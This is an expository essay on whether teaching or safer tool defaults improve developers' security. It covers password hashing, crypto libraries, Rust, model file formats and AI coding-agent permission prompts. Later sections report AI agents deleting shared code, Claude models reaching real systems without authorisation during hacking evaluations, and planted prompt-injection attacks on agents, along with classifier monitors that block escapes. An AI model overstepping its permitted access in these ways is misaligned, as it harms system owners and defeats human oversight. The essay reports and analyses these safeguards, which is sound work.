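A website that saves passwords as ordinary text exposes them all to anyone who copies its database. Developers are supposed to save a *hash* instead, the result of a calculation that is impractical to reverse. At each login, the site repeats the calculation on the password the user typed and compares the results. A good method is deliberately slow, so that guessing passwords takes longer. It also mixes in a random value called a *salt*, so that two people with the same password have different hashes.

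In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues gave 20 computer science students in Bonn up to a day to write the registration code for a social network. They told half the students to store the passwords securely, and told the rest that the study was about the usability of programming frameworks. Half of each group used Spring, a framework with a ready-made function for secure storage, and the other half used JSF, which has none. The researchers counted a solution as secure if it scored at least six points out of seven, which corresponds to good industry practice.

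| Secure solutions | Spring | JSF |
|---|---|---|
| Told to store passwords securely | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Not told | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

All ten students in the bottom row scored zero. Spring's function did not help them because it was opt-in, so a student had to think of using it. The researchers looked for a popular framework that stores passwords securely by default and found none, so the experiment could not test a default. They suspect one would be hard to build because it would have to stop developers from saving whatever text they like.

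Ignorance does not explain the zeros very well. In a pilot study, some students who had not been told about security went back and added secure storage once the final survey's questions mentioned it. The four students with secure solutions also rated their own security expertise lower on average than the other sixteen did (12.5 versus 16.3 on a scale from 4 to 28), and one of the four gave the lowest rating of all. With so few people, this doesn't show that expertise is useless, but students evidently didn't need much of it to succeed, and having plenty didn't guarantee success.

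Many students said they would have taken more care for a real company. To check, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelance developers to finish the registration page of a photo-sharing site (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). They left one freelancer out of the main comparison because he suspected a study. Of the 21 whose job description asked for secure storage, 13 hashed the passwords in their first submission, compared with 4 of the other 21.

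That is a much larger effect than any lesson had in the big phishing trials, but it may partly reflect who accepted the job. The researchers assigned freelancers to a job description at random, but the freelancers could decline. About half accepted when the description mentioned security, compared with nearly three-quarters when it did not. Those who declined the secure version may have included some who would have done it badly.

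The count of 13 successes is also generous, because the researchers accepted any hash, including MD5, an old method that now lets attackers test password guesses very quickly. By the stricter standard of the student study, 5 of the 21 freelancers who had been asked to store passwords securely did so, as did 2 of the 21 who had not been asked. The researchers then asked 18 freelancers who had delivered an unprotected solution to add security. Half of them did so within about three hours, and one wanted another €20 for it. By the end, 29 of the 43 freelancers had used a hash, but only 11 met the stricter standard.

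So a request gets developers to think about security, but many of them then use whatever method they learned years ago. Better teaching might correct that. The same study contains a hint that better libraries would too, because the hashing methods differed in how a developer came to add a salt. These counts come from the final submissions:

| Method | How the salt gets in | Freelancers | Any salt | Random salt |
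|---|---|---|---|---|
| bcrypt | Automatically | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| PBKDF2 | The developer has to supply one | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Other hashes, such as MD5 | The developer has to think of it | 17 | 3 | 1 |

The freelancers chose their own methods, so those who chose bcrypt may have known more than the others. But bcrypt adds a salt automatically, so they did not need to know what a salt was.

### Libraries that leave fewer decisions

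In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues gave short encryption tasks to 256 Python programmers from GitHub and assigned each programmer one of five libraries (ready-made code that a program can call on). PyCrypto, the most popular, and M2Crypto left technical choices such as the type of encryption to the programmer. The designers of the other three had tried to make them easier to use, mostly by removing such choices. The invented scenario involved people whose devices might be confiscated and hacked, so all the programmers knew that security mattered.

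The table compares each library with PyCrypto on the simpler tasks, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. The second column covers only code that worked.

| Library | Odds ratio for working code | Odds ratio for secure code |
|---|---|---|
| M2Crypto | 0.26 | 2.2 (not significant) |
| cryptography.io | 1.7 (not significant) | 19.3 |
| Keyczar | 0.10 | 24.5 |
| PyNaCl | 1.6 (not significant) | 11.3 |

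Keyczar has the best figure for security and the worst for working code. Its 37 users attempted 91 tasks and produced working code for 23 and secure code for 18. Most of them would have had to find another library or give up on encryption. Acar and colleagues blame poor documentation and missing examples more than the interface itself. The few people who got Keyczar working may also have been unusually skilled or patient, which would make the library look safer than it is.

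A comparison within cryptography.io avoids some of these problems. The library has a simple layer for common jobs and a low-level one for everything else. The simple layer covered the tasks in the table, and on those the library's users did far better than PyCrypto's, with an odds ratio of 19. The harder tasks, which used separate keys for encrypting and decrypting, needed the low-level layer, and the odds ratio fell to about 1.5. Acar and colleagues think the change of layer explains the drop. If so, a safe interface protects developers mainly on the tasks it covers.

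Examples helped programmers get their code working, and those who pasted in code had about three times the odds of a working solution. PyCrypto's fairly good documentation partly offset the effect of its complexity on whether code worked, but not on whether it was secure. In about a fifth of the working solutions, the programmer wrongly believed the code was secure.

### Courses for developers

An employer whose developers still use MD5 might well send them on a secure coding course. To find out whether the course helped, researchers would have to assign developers to it at random and count the vulnerabilities in code they wrote months later. A quiz would not be enough, since some of the Bonn students could store passwords securely but didn't do so.

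The password and encryption experiments varied the request, the framework or the library, but not the teaching, so they did not test whether training developers works. In *Safe Coding*, a Google technical report, Kern (2025) asserts that educating developers has not reduced common vulnerabilities to an acceptable level. This may be right, but it is the judgement of an engineer who works on the alternative, not a trial result. The case against secure-coding courses is therefore much weaker than the case against phishing training, which rests on large randomised experiments.

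Programmers' existing knowledge offers some indirect evidence about training. In the study by Acar and colleagues, programmers with a security background had 1.57 times the odds of writing secure code (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 2.61). The benefit is plausible but small compared with the effect of library choice, and it could be due to chance. These programmers were also, if anything, more likely to believe wrongly that their code was secure. The freelancers who had stored passwords before did not do noticeably better, though the sample could have revealed only a large difference. In an earlier experiment with 307 GitHub users, cited by Naiakshina and colleagues, more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of a course, because people with a security background have usually chosen the subject and spent years on it.

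The freelancer study could be adapted into a fairly cheap test of whether security training still affects what developers do months later, when nobody reminds them. Researchers could give one group a course and a second group none, then hire both three months later for an ordinary job that doesn't mention security. A third group, also without the course, would get the same job with a request for secure storage. With 100 people per group at €200 each, the developers' fees would total €60,000.

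### Making script injection hard to write

Suppose a shopping site's search page displays "You are searching for shoes" and takes the word "shoes" from its own web address. If the developer inserts that text carelessly, an attacker can replace it with a small program and send somebody the link. The link leads to the genuine site, so the usual advice about checking the address does not help. The victim's browser runs the program as if the shop had written it, and the program can read the shop's cookies or act in the victim's name. This attack is called *cross-site scripting*, or XSS.

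Developers have known about XSS for more than two decades and keep making the mistake, partly because in real software the text may pass through several servers and databases before it reaches the page. Wang, Bangert and Kern, in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, describe how Google took the decision away from them. A developer might once have written this:

`document.write(html)`

Google's compiler, the program that checks and converts code before use, now rejects that line. The developer has to write something like this instead:

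`safeDocumentWrite(document, SafeHtml.sanitize(html))`

The new function accepts only values of the type SafeHtml, and a developer can't just label text as safe. The value has to come from fixed text in the program, an approved template, or a sanitiser that strips out anything a browser might run. If none of these will do, a security expert has to review the code and approve an exception.

Like an embedded phishing lesson, the compiler's error message appears right after a mistake. But it appears before the mistake can hurt anyone, it often suggests the correction, and developers cannot get past it by closing it, because code with errors cannot enter Google's shared repository. In the terms used for MFA, this is a requirement, not a default.

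In one product whose team adopted the system early, outsiders reported ten XSS bugs of the relevant kind in the year before adoption, two during adoption and one in the year after. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a ten-to-one split between the years before and after would occur by chance about 1% of the time. But the team also spent a year cleaning up its old code, and a team that has just had ten such bugs is likely to take more care anyway.

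The company-wide figures are more persuasive. From early 2018, this kind of XSS made up a falling share of the serious vulnerabilities that outsiders reported. Over the same period, a growing share of the XSS bugs came from old code that Google had exempted from the checks, even though the amount of exempted code was shrinking. A general improvement in security would probably have reduced the bugs in both old and new code. According to Google's *Secure by design*, hundreds of services that have fully adopted the company's recommended frameworks now have about one reported XSS bug a year in total.

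As well as using the compiler, Google ran an awareness campaign in October 2018 that asked engineers to fix old code. Engineers sent in many questions during the campaign. Afterwards the security team got about one question a week, although engineers were submitting roughly 10,000 changes to this kind of code weekly, so most developers seem to have managed without much teaching.

### Rust in Android

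In the older programming languages C and C++, a small mistake can let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it, and attackers use such mistakes to take control of devices. Rust is a *memory-safe* language. Its compiler rejects many of these errors, and the finished program checks for others as it runs. Google has been writing a growing share of the new code for its Android phone system in Rust.

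*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors accounted for less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 for the first time. The usual figure in the industry is about 70%. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by the time Google published an update in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share didn't fall just because other kinds of bug became more common.

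Vander Stoep also claims that Rust code has a thousand times fewer memory vulnerabilities per line than C and C++ code. Google has found one such vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million lines. One bug is very little to base a rate on, but even if the expected number were five or six, the rate would still be roughly 900 times lower. A greater concern is that people have had much longer to find bugs in the old code. The gap is too wide for this to explain all of it, but the exact multiple deserves little weight.

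Developers usually have to give something up for security, but with Rust they may not have to. Google rolls back medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as similar changes in C++, and reviewers spend about 25% less time on Rust changes. These comparisons were not randomised, so the differences may partly reflect teams choosing Rust for the parts of the system that suit it. But if Rust also saves developers work, the reasons Herley found for ignoring security advice do not apply to it.

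Google's developers still need training when they use Rust. They have to learn the language, and Vander Stoep suspects that reviews of Rust code became quicker between 2023 and 2024 because developers' expertise grew. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the developer takes over some of the compiler's responsibility. After the near miss, Google began preparing a course module on unsafe code. This is a narrower task than teaching every programmer to avoid every memory error.

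### Blocking leaked secrets

Developers sometimes leave passwords or access keys in the code they upload to GitHub, where anyone can copy them. Help Net Security's *GitHub push protection now on by default for public repositories* reports that they leaked more than 10 million such secrets in 2022, in about a billion uploads. That is about one secret per hundred uploads, though the developers presumably knew that passwords should stay private.

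GitHub's *push protection* blocks an upload that contains a recognisable secret. The developer can then remove the secret or override the block. According to GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024), the tool covers more than 200 types of secret. GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) explains that the tool blocks only the types it can identify with few false alarms, which gives developers a reason to take each block seriously. A password that looks like an ordinary word will often get through.

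Unlike Google's compiler rule, this protection is a default in the strict sense. GitHub offered it to individual developers as an option in August 2023 and began turning it on for public repositories (shared folders of code) in early 2024. A related change in March 2024 also turned on scanning for secrets already in a repository. That change applied only to new public repositories owned by personal accounts (GitHub, *Secret scanning and push protection are enabled by default*, 2024), so older repositories and those owned by organisations kept their existing settings.

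GitHub detected more than a million leaked secrets in the first weeks of 2024. That figure shows how common leaks were when GitHub introduced the default, but not how much the default reduced them. The most useful figures would be how many secrets the system blocks and how often developers override it. GitHub's *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations* (2023) describes a feature that gives organisations both counts for their own repositories, so GitHub could presumably publish them for the whole site. Until it does, the case for this default rests mostly on the expectation that it should work.

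### Code that an AI assistant wrote

The password experiments took place before AI coding assistants came into wide use, so their results may not apply to code that a model writes. Researchers could test this by giving an assistant the Bonn task a few hundred times, with and without a request for secure storage, and scoring the code on the same seven points. They would have to repeat the test for each new model. If the request made as much difference as it did for the freelancers, a company could add it to every task automatically instead of relying on developers to remember it.

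The freelancer study also shows what a client who knows nothing about security might accept. The researchers played such a client, asking for improvements when they saw a password in plain text and accepting anything that looked scrambled. They therefore accepted work from eight freelancers who had used Base64, a way of rewriting data that anyone can reverse in a moment. One of the eight assured them that it was very tough to decrypt.

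A developer who asks an assistant for secure code is in a similar position. She may get good code, but if she can't tell Base64 from bcrypt, she has to take the assistant's explanation on trust. Developers had this problem before AI. At least 16 of the freelancers had copied their security code from the internet, and six of those had copied MD5.

Training still has a purpose here, but developers would need less practice in writing secure code from memory and more in saying what they want and recognising a bad answer. It is uncertain how well a course can teach them to recognise bad answers, given how often Acar's programmers misjudged code they had written themselves. Google's compiler has an advantage here because it automatically rejects an unsafe line, no matter who or what wrote it, and can examine far more code in a day than a reviewer can.

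### Who designs the safe tool

Tools that let most developers stop thinking about security have to be built by people who know a great deal about it. Google's engineers read the web standards by hand to list every function that could run an attacker's code. They wrote the replacements, changed two compilers, and took turns answering questions and reviewing exceptions. Google also keeps its code in one place and builds it with one system, so a new rule reaches tens of thousands of engineers at once. Few organisations have the specialists or that much control. Kern accepts that experts still need to reason about security, but argues that safe design confines this work to a small part of the program.

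This is a serious objection to telling every company to build its own safe tools, but most companies can use somebody else's. Rust and bcrypt are free, and Google has published most of its compiler checks. Web browsers can enforce a similar rule through a feature called Trusted Types. Kotowicz's *Prevent DOM-based cross-site scripting vulnerabilities with Trusted Types* explains that the feature makes the dangerous functions safe by default, and that developers can add it to browsers that lack it. The freelancers who used bcrypt benefited from its designers' expertise without any contact with them.

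Security expertise is not enough to design such a tool, though. Security experts built Keyczar to make encryption easier and safer, but most attempts to use it failed. Designers would need to watch ordinary programmers try the tool before recommending it to everyone. Some mistakes are also hard for a language or library to prevent. A compiler can reject text from an unchecked source, but it won't detect that a page shows one customer another customer's invoice unless somebody has specified who may see what.

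A company that adopts a safe tool also has to decide who may approve exceptions. At Google, security experts review fewer than one in a thousand changes to this kind of code. At that rate, a small firm making 100 such changes a week would need about five reviews a year, few enough to pay an outside specialist to do them. If developers could approve their own exceptions instead, the requirement would become a default that a developer in a hurry could turn off.

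## Changed defaults in AI development tools

The makers of AI development tools have recently changed some default settings to make developers' work safer. Researchers or the companies have measured what developers did after a few of these changes. The longest record concerns the files used to share trained models.

### Model files that can run code

Training a large model is expensive, so developers often download one that somebody else has trained. Many get it from Hugging Face, a website that hosts millions of models. A model consists mostly of numbers, called *weights*, which a program saves to a file. For years the usual format was *pickle*, which comes with the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved, and Python follows them when it loads the file. If an attacker wrote the instructions, loading the model can run the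 attacker's program. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that warnings about this date back to 2011, and that researchers have found models on Hugging Face that steal login details.

Hugging Face responded with *safetensors*, a format that holds a short description followed by the raw numbers, so the file contains no code to run. PyTorch, the main library for building models, instead added *restricted loading*, which still reads pickle files but carries out only instructions on an approved list. Both were optional at first.

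| Date | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Hugging Face releases safetensors | Option |
| November 2022 | PyTorch adds restricted loading | Option |
| Late 2023 | Hugging Face's Transformers library saves models as safetensors | Default |
| January 2025 | PyTorch 2.6 restricts loading | Default |

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* describes a security audit that came before the Transformers change. According to the release notes, *pypi transformers 4.35.0*, the library already used the safetensors file when a model came in both formats. Developers can keep saving in the old format by adding a setting to each save command.

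PyTorch (2025) called its new default, which restricts what can be loaded from saved files, an important security improvement, although it stopped some existing code from working. In *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explains that users had seen warnings about the change since version 2.4. Files that contain only weights load as before. A file that contains a whole saved model now fails to load unless the developer turns the restriction off, which takes one short addition to the code. Some other files fail until the developer approves the kinds of object in them.

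### How many models still use pickle

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that were older than safetensors and still active in 2024. By August 2024, roughly 400 had added a safetensors file. In 95.7% of the 418 additions, the owner had accepted a file made by Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool. Almost all of these repositories also kept the pickle file.

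Owners made about 18 additions without the tool, mostly after November 2023, around the time that Transformers began saving in the new format. This timing is consistent with the default working, but the number of additions is small.

Across some 35,000 repositories, owners accepted 13.9% of the tool's conversions to safetensors and left 83.5% unanswered. Casey and colleagues suspect distrust or a lack of interest. Another likely reason is that anyone can request a conversion of any public model, so many offers must have gone to people who had abandoned the project. In the 27 cases where developers discussed the offer at any length, they worried mainly about whether the converted model would still work properly, and some reported corrupted files or worse results. As with Rust, a safer tool is easier to adopt when it also saves time. One developer liked safetensors more for its faster loading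 than for its security.

Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files in March 2025. Only 21% of models were available only as pickle files. This second figure is more useful because Transformers ignores a pickle file when the repository also has a safe one. PyTorch had changed its default only two months earlier, so this count can't show the effect of that change.

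*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, compared with 44.9% in the earlier count. The two figures can't be compared directly, because *DITTO* counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier count included old ones, whose owners rarely delete anything. New repositories may have been moving away from pickle well before PyTorch changed its default. Testing this would require counting each year's new repositories in the same way.

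### When a library turns the default off

Some developers keep using pickle out of habit, and others because their model is difficult to convert or contains more than weights. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 of the most downloaded pickle-only repositories against PyTorch's approved list and found that 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that would not load. Restricted loading therefore causes users no problems with the large majority of these repositories, but the 219 that failed the check had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

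Those failures put pressure on the maintainers of other libraries. Flair, a library for analysing text, switches PyTorch's restriction off so that its own models will load. People who use Flair's loading command never see the choice. Studies of defaults usually assume that people who decline a protection do so only for themselves, but here a few maintainers declined it for all their users. A count of developers who had turned the setting off would leave out those users.

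Kellas and colleagues tried to reduce the pressure to turn off restrictions by tailoring them to each library. Their program, PickleBall, reads a library's source code to determine what its models legitimately need, and permits only that. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. Some maintainers would still have a reason to turn it off, because about a fifth of the harmless models failed to load.

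Without a restriction, users depend on Hugging Face's scanner, which labels suspicious files. Qin and colleagues found that it labeled about a third of scanned files "caution" (2,998 of 8,859), too many for a developer to learn much from the label. It labeled another 21 files "unsafe", and their analysis found that all 21 were harmless.

### A template for describing models

Hugging Face also tries to influence how developers document their models. It offers a template for *model cards*, with headings for topics such as what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. The template is a much weaker measure than restricted loading because developers have to fill it in, while the restriction applies even if they do nothing.

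*What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined about 32,000 model cards, including how often developers completed each section and how that changed over time. It found that models with more downloads had longer cards. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) described the cards of the most downloaded models as mostly incomplete, with some barely changed from other cards, and noted that Hugging Face set no strict requirements for their content.

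Newer counts vary with the sample. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models by Pepe and colleagues, in which 14% disclosed their training data, 18% gave information about bias and 32% named a licence. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 model cards from different kinds of model. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, and about 20% discussed how interpretable the model was. The difference between the two results doesn't show that documentation has improved, because the larger sample presumably included many models that hardly anyone uses.

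Developers seem most willing to write down what they already know. They chose the architecture and ran the evaluation, but to list unsuitable uses they have to think about other people's projects. A heading may remind them to do so, much as the request for secure storage reminded the freelancers hired by Naiakshina and colleagues. The template's effect is unknown, because these studies describe existing cards and don't compare them with what the same developers would have written without it. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study in which the 1,000 most downloaded models had better documentation than the 1,000 least downloaded, but this doesn't settle the question, because a large company can afford both a good model and someone to write about it.

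Hugging Face could test the template by showing it to a random half of the people who upload a model and giving the rest a blank page. Experts would need to judge the answers, since anyone can fill in the limitations section by pasting a paragraph from another card. Pre-filled answers would suit the architecture section, where software can often supply the facts, but they would make the limitations section look complete without telling readers anything about the model.

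### Permission prompts in coding agents

A *coding agent* is an AI program that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer to complete a task. It can do damage even without an attacker. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes one incident in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, and another in which it tried to change a live database.

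By default, Claude Code originally had to ask for approval before every file change and command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

An approval rate of 97% does not prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful person would approve 99% of commands if one in a hundred were dangerous. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

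| What people saw | Share who continued or approved |
|---|---|
| Phishing warning in Firefox, 2013 | 9.1% |
| Phishing warning in Chrome, 2013 | 18.0% |
| Certificate warning in Chrome, 2013 | 70.2% |
| Permission prompts in Claude Code, 2026 | 97% |
| Dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment | 86.4% |

The phishing warnings in Akhawe and Felt's browser study were rare and nearly always correct, and most people obeyed them. Permission prompts appear dozens of times a day, and the requested actions are nearly always harmless, so developers get used to approving them. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this decline, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they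 seem to read requests that are infrequent and substantial.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because the testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment. This may have made them less careful than a developer with her own database at risk, just as laboratory settings made people less careful about browser warnings. Even in real use, though, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off completely. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules approving certain commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

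### Replacing the prompts

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Enterprise customers still had to opt in at first. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, checks risky kinds of action before the agent carries them out. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the ordinary permission prompts return.

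The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands from the experiment and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. That error rate would be a nuisance in a mail filter, but a blocked agent can often try something else.

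Auto mode protects developers less than reading every prompt closely would, as Anthropic says, but more than approving everything. Some of the people who need it most may not get it, because anyone who had already chosen another default keeps that default, perhaps after one message suggesting a change. Suppose the quarter of sessions that start without prompts stay that way, all the others move to auto mode, and dangerous commands are equally common in both groups. The share of dangerous commands blocked would then rise from about 10% to 67%, compared with 89% if every session moved to auto mode.

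Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is closer to a measure of harm than anything available for model files. However, users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because their work was delicate. The percentages also exclude unflagged sessions. They predate the switch, and the announcement came too early to include how many people kept the new default.

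A test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, offers a cleaner comparison. Trajectory Labs planted hostile instructions in material that agents would read, which is close to phishing with the agent as the recipient. Against OpenAI's agent Codex, 19.0% of the attacks succeeded when it had full access to the computer, and 5.8% succeeded in a mode that reviews its actions automatically. The model was the same in both, so the review prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. No attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the newest ones even without it, so auto mode had almost no attacks left to prevent. A competitor of OpenAI paid for the test, and OpenAI has since updated its review mode.

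A *sandbox* limits what the agent can reach, for example to one folder and no network, whatever command the agent runs, so it relies less on anyone's judgement. Claude Code offers one as an option. Anthropic calls it safe but high-maintenance, because developers have to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Neither of Anthropic's detailed posts gives the number of users who turned it on. Auto mode uses part of this idea by letting the agent edit files without a check inside the project folder, where the developer can review and undo the changes.

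Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It reports that auto mode users on business plans submit about 25% more code changes, but those users chose the mode themselves, so the mode may not account for the whole difference. The company ran or paid for nearly all of this research. An independent repeat of the experiment, with developers working on their own projects, would be more informative than another vendor test.

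### Test environments with an open connection

AI companies test whether their models can break into computers, and try to run these tests in closed environments where a model can't hurt anyone. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside evaluator's test environment had an internet connection it should not have had. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, and the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking so that the testers could see their full ability.

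The first incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

Anthropic paused its external tests of hacking ability and introduced several changes before resuming them.

| Change | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|
| Test environments have no internet access by default | Setting |
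| A classifier blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person | Automatic control |
| Evaluators check the configuration before every evaluation | Procedure |
| Evaluators let the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision | Procedure |
| Evaluators confirm that the task has a solution | Procedure |
| Prompts tell the model what it may and may not access | Instruction to the model |

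The no-internet setting is the least new of these defaults, because the environments were already supposed to be closed. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on configuration alone to keep them closed. Somebody set one up wrongly, and nobody checked. The main lesson is that a safe default needs a test to confirm that it is in force.

Evaluators should now tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that it has no access. If that claim is false, the model may conclude that the real systems it finds are part of the exercise. The new instruction still applies when the connection is open, although the model may not obey it.

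Anthropic's list of changes includes no new course for staff. But people still have to carry out the checks, and the company can only ask outside evaluators to commit to them. In a separate review of its model training environments, Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct alerts from automated checks as false alarms.

Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of a closed environment to reach forbidden systems. It did find various configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. So the original mistake was probably not isolated. The August account describes the new checks but doesn't report how many environments have failed them, so it doesn't show what effect they have had.

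A no-internet default also would not have helped in an incident that Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Its testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a badly configured exercise with no permitted solution.

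### Safety filters that do not cover everyone

Anthropic's public models come with filters that block certain requests, such as those for help writing malicious software. The company gives some outside testers versions with weaker filters.

Coverage can also fail by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The 133 million figure includes all unfiltered chats, whether dangerous or not. The incident shows that a filter can be on for the public and still miss a large group of users, but it does not show how well the filter works where it runs. To show that, a company would have to publish how many requests its filter blocks, how many of those were harmless, and how many dangerous requests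 it misses.

### Adoption and safety

A developer can accept a safe default and still be exposed. *CVE-2026-24747*, published by the Linux distribution Debian, describes a flaw in PyTorch's restricted loading. Before version 2.10, a specially made model file could corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code even with the restriction on. Debian lists PyTorch 2.6.0, the release that made restricted loading the default, as vulnerable. A survey of settings would have counted users of that release as protected, but they also needed the update that fixed the flaw.

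These cases give fairly good evidence that developers tend to go along with what their tools do. Owners who moved to safetensors mostly accepted a file that a program had made, and users of Claude Code approved nearly everything they were asked to approve. The cases give much less evidence that fewer people were harmed. The studies of model files count formats and downloads, but none counts computers that a malicious model took over. The figures on coding agents come closer to measuring harm, but they come from tests and from users who chose their own settings.

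Anthropic could have learned more by switching a random half of its users to auto mode a month before the rest. It could then have compared serious accidents per thousand sessions between the two groups, including sessions of people who turned auto mode off. Break-ins from test environments are too rare for such a comparison, so it would be more practical to measure how often the check before an evaluation finds a connection that should be closed.

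## Teaching AI practitioners, and the limits of the comparison with phishing

Teaching developers about safety may be worthwhile even if they mostly keep the settings their tools come with, because a course can change what they know, what they say they would do, which jobs they take or what they do at work. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. Only a change in what they do at work is comparable to a lower click rate on phishing emails, and researchers have rarely measured it.

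### A code of ethics and eleven dilemmas

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, publishes a code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects what developers say they would do. They recruited 63 software engineering students, who got extra credit for taking part, and 105 professionals with at least five years' experience.

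Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer and worked through eleven dilemmas. Seven came from questions that programmers had posted online, and four from an older study of business students. For each dilemma, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, and they saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

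The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, among students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less whenever it detected an official test. Among professionals, 43% of those with the code said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 38% of those without it.

But with only about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. A rough 95% interval for that difference runs from 13 percentage points fewer people willing to cheat to 24 points more. The code's effect could have been several times that of phishing training at UC San Diego Health and still gone undetected. The comparison group had also just read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general reminder.

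The participants also reported only what they intended to do, and none of them had a manager waiting for the software. McNamara and colleagues used a questionnaire partly because people in their pilot interviews were uncomfortable discussing decisions they had faced.

A follow-up result was more hopeful. When asked whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students who would (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that seeing the consequences of a similar decision may influence developers. But students weren't randomly assigned to know the story, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways. A fair test would give half the participants a page about the scandal and the other half a page of principles.

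*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites the experiment to question whether guidelines change individual decisions. The experiment is good evidence that handing people a code of ethics has little effect, but weak evidence about a course with cases, practice and discussion.

### Advice compared with better data

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, measured what people built. About 400 machine learning engineers, most of them on a university bootcamp and the rest freelancers, each wrote an algorithm to predict people's maths performance from details in a job application. They then applied it to 20,000 people whose real test scores the researchers knew. The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four groups:

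| Group | Data for building the algorithm | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrepresentative | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Unrepresentative | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Reminder and guidance | Unrepresentative | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting for unrepresentative data |

Most of the bias in the predictions came from the data, and engineers with better data produced less biased algorithms. About a third of that benefit came from their working harder and responding more to incentives. The reminder made algorithms more accurate, mainly by making their errors less erratic rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias, but most of those given it didn't follow it, and the algorithms in that group were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

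This resembles the result for embedded phishing training, where people who finished an interactive lesson did better but few finished one. The same caution applies, because engineers who understood the guidance may have been more skilled to begin with. Reading a short paper is also very different from taking a course.

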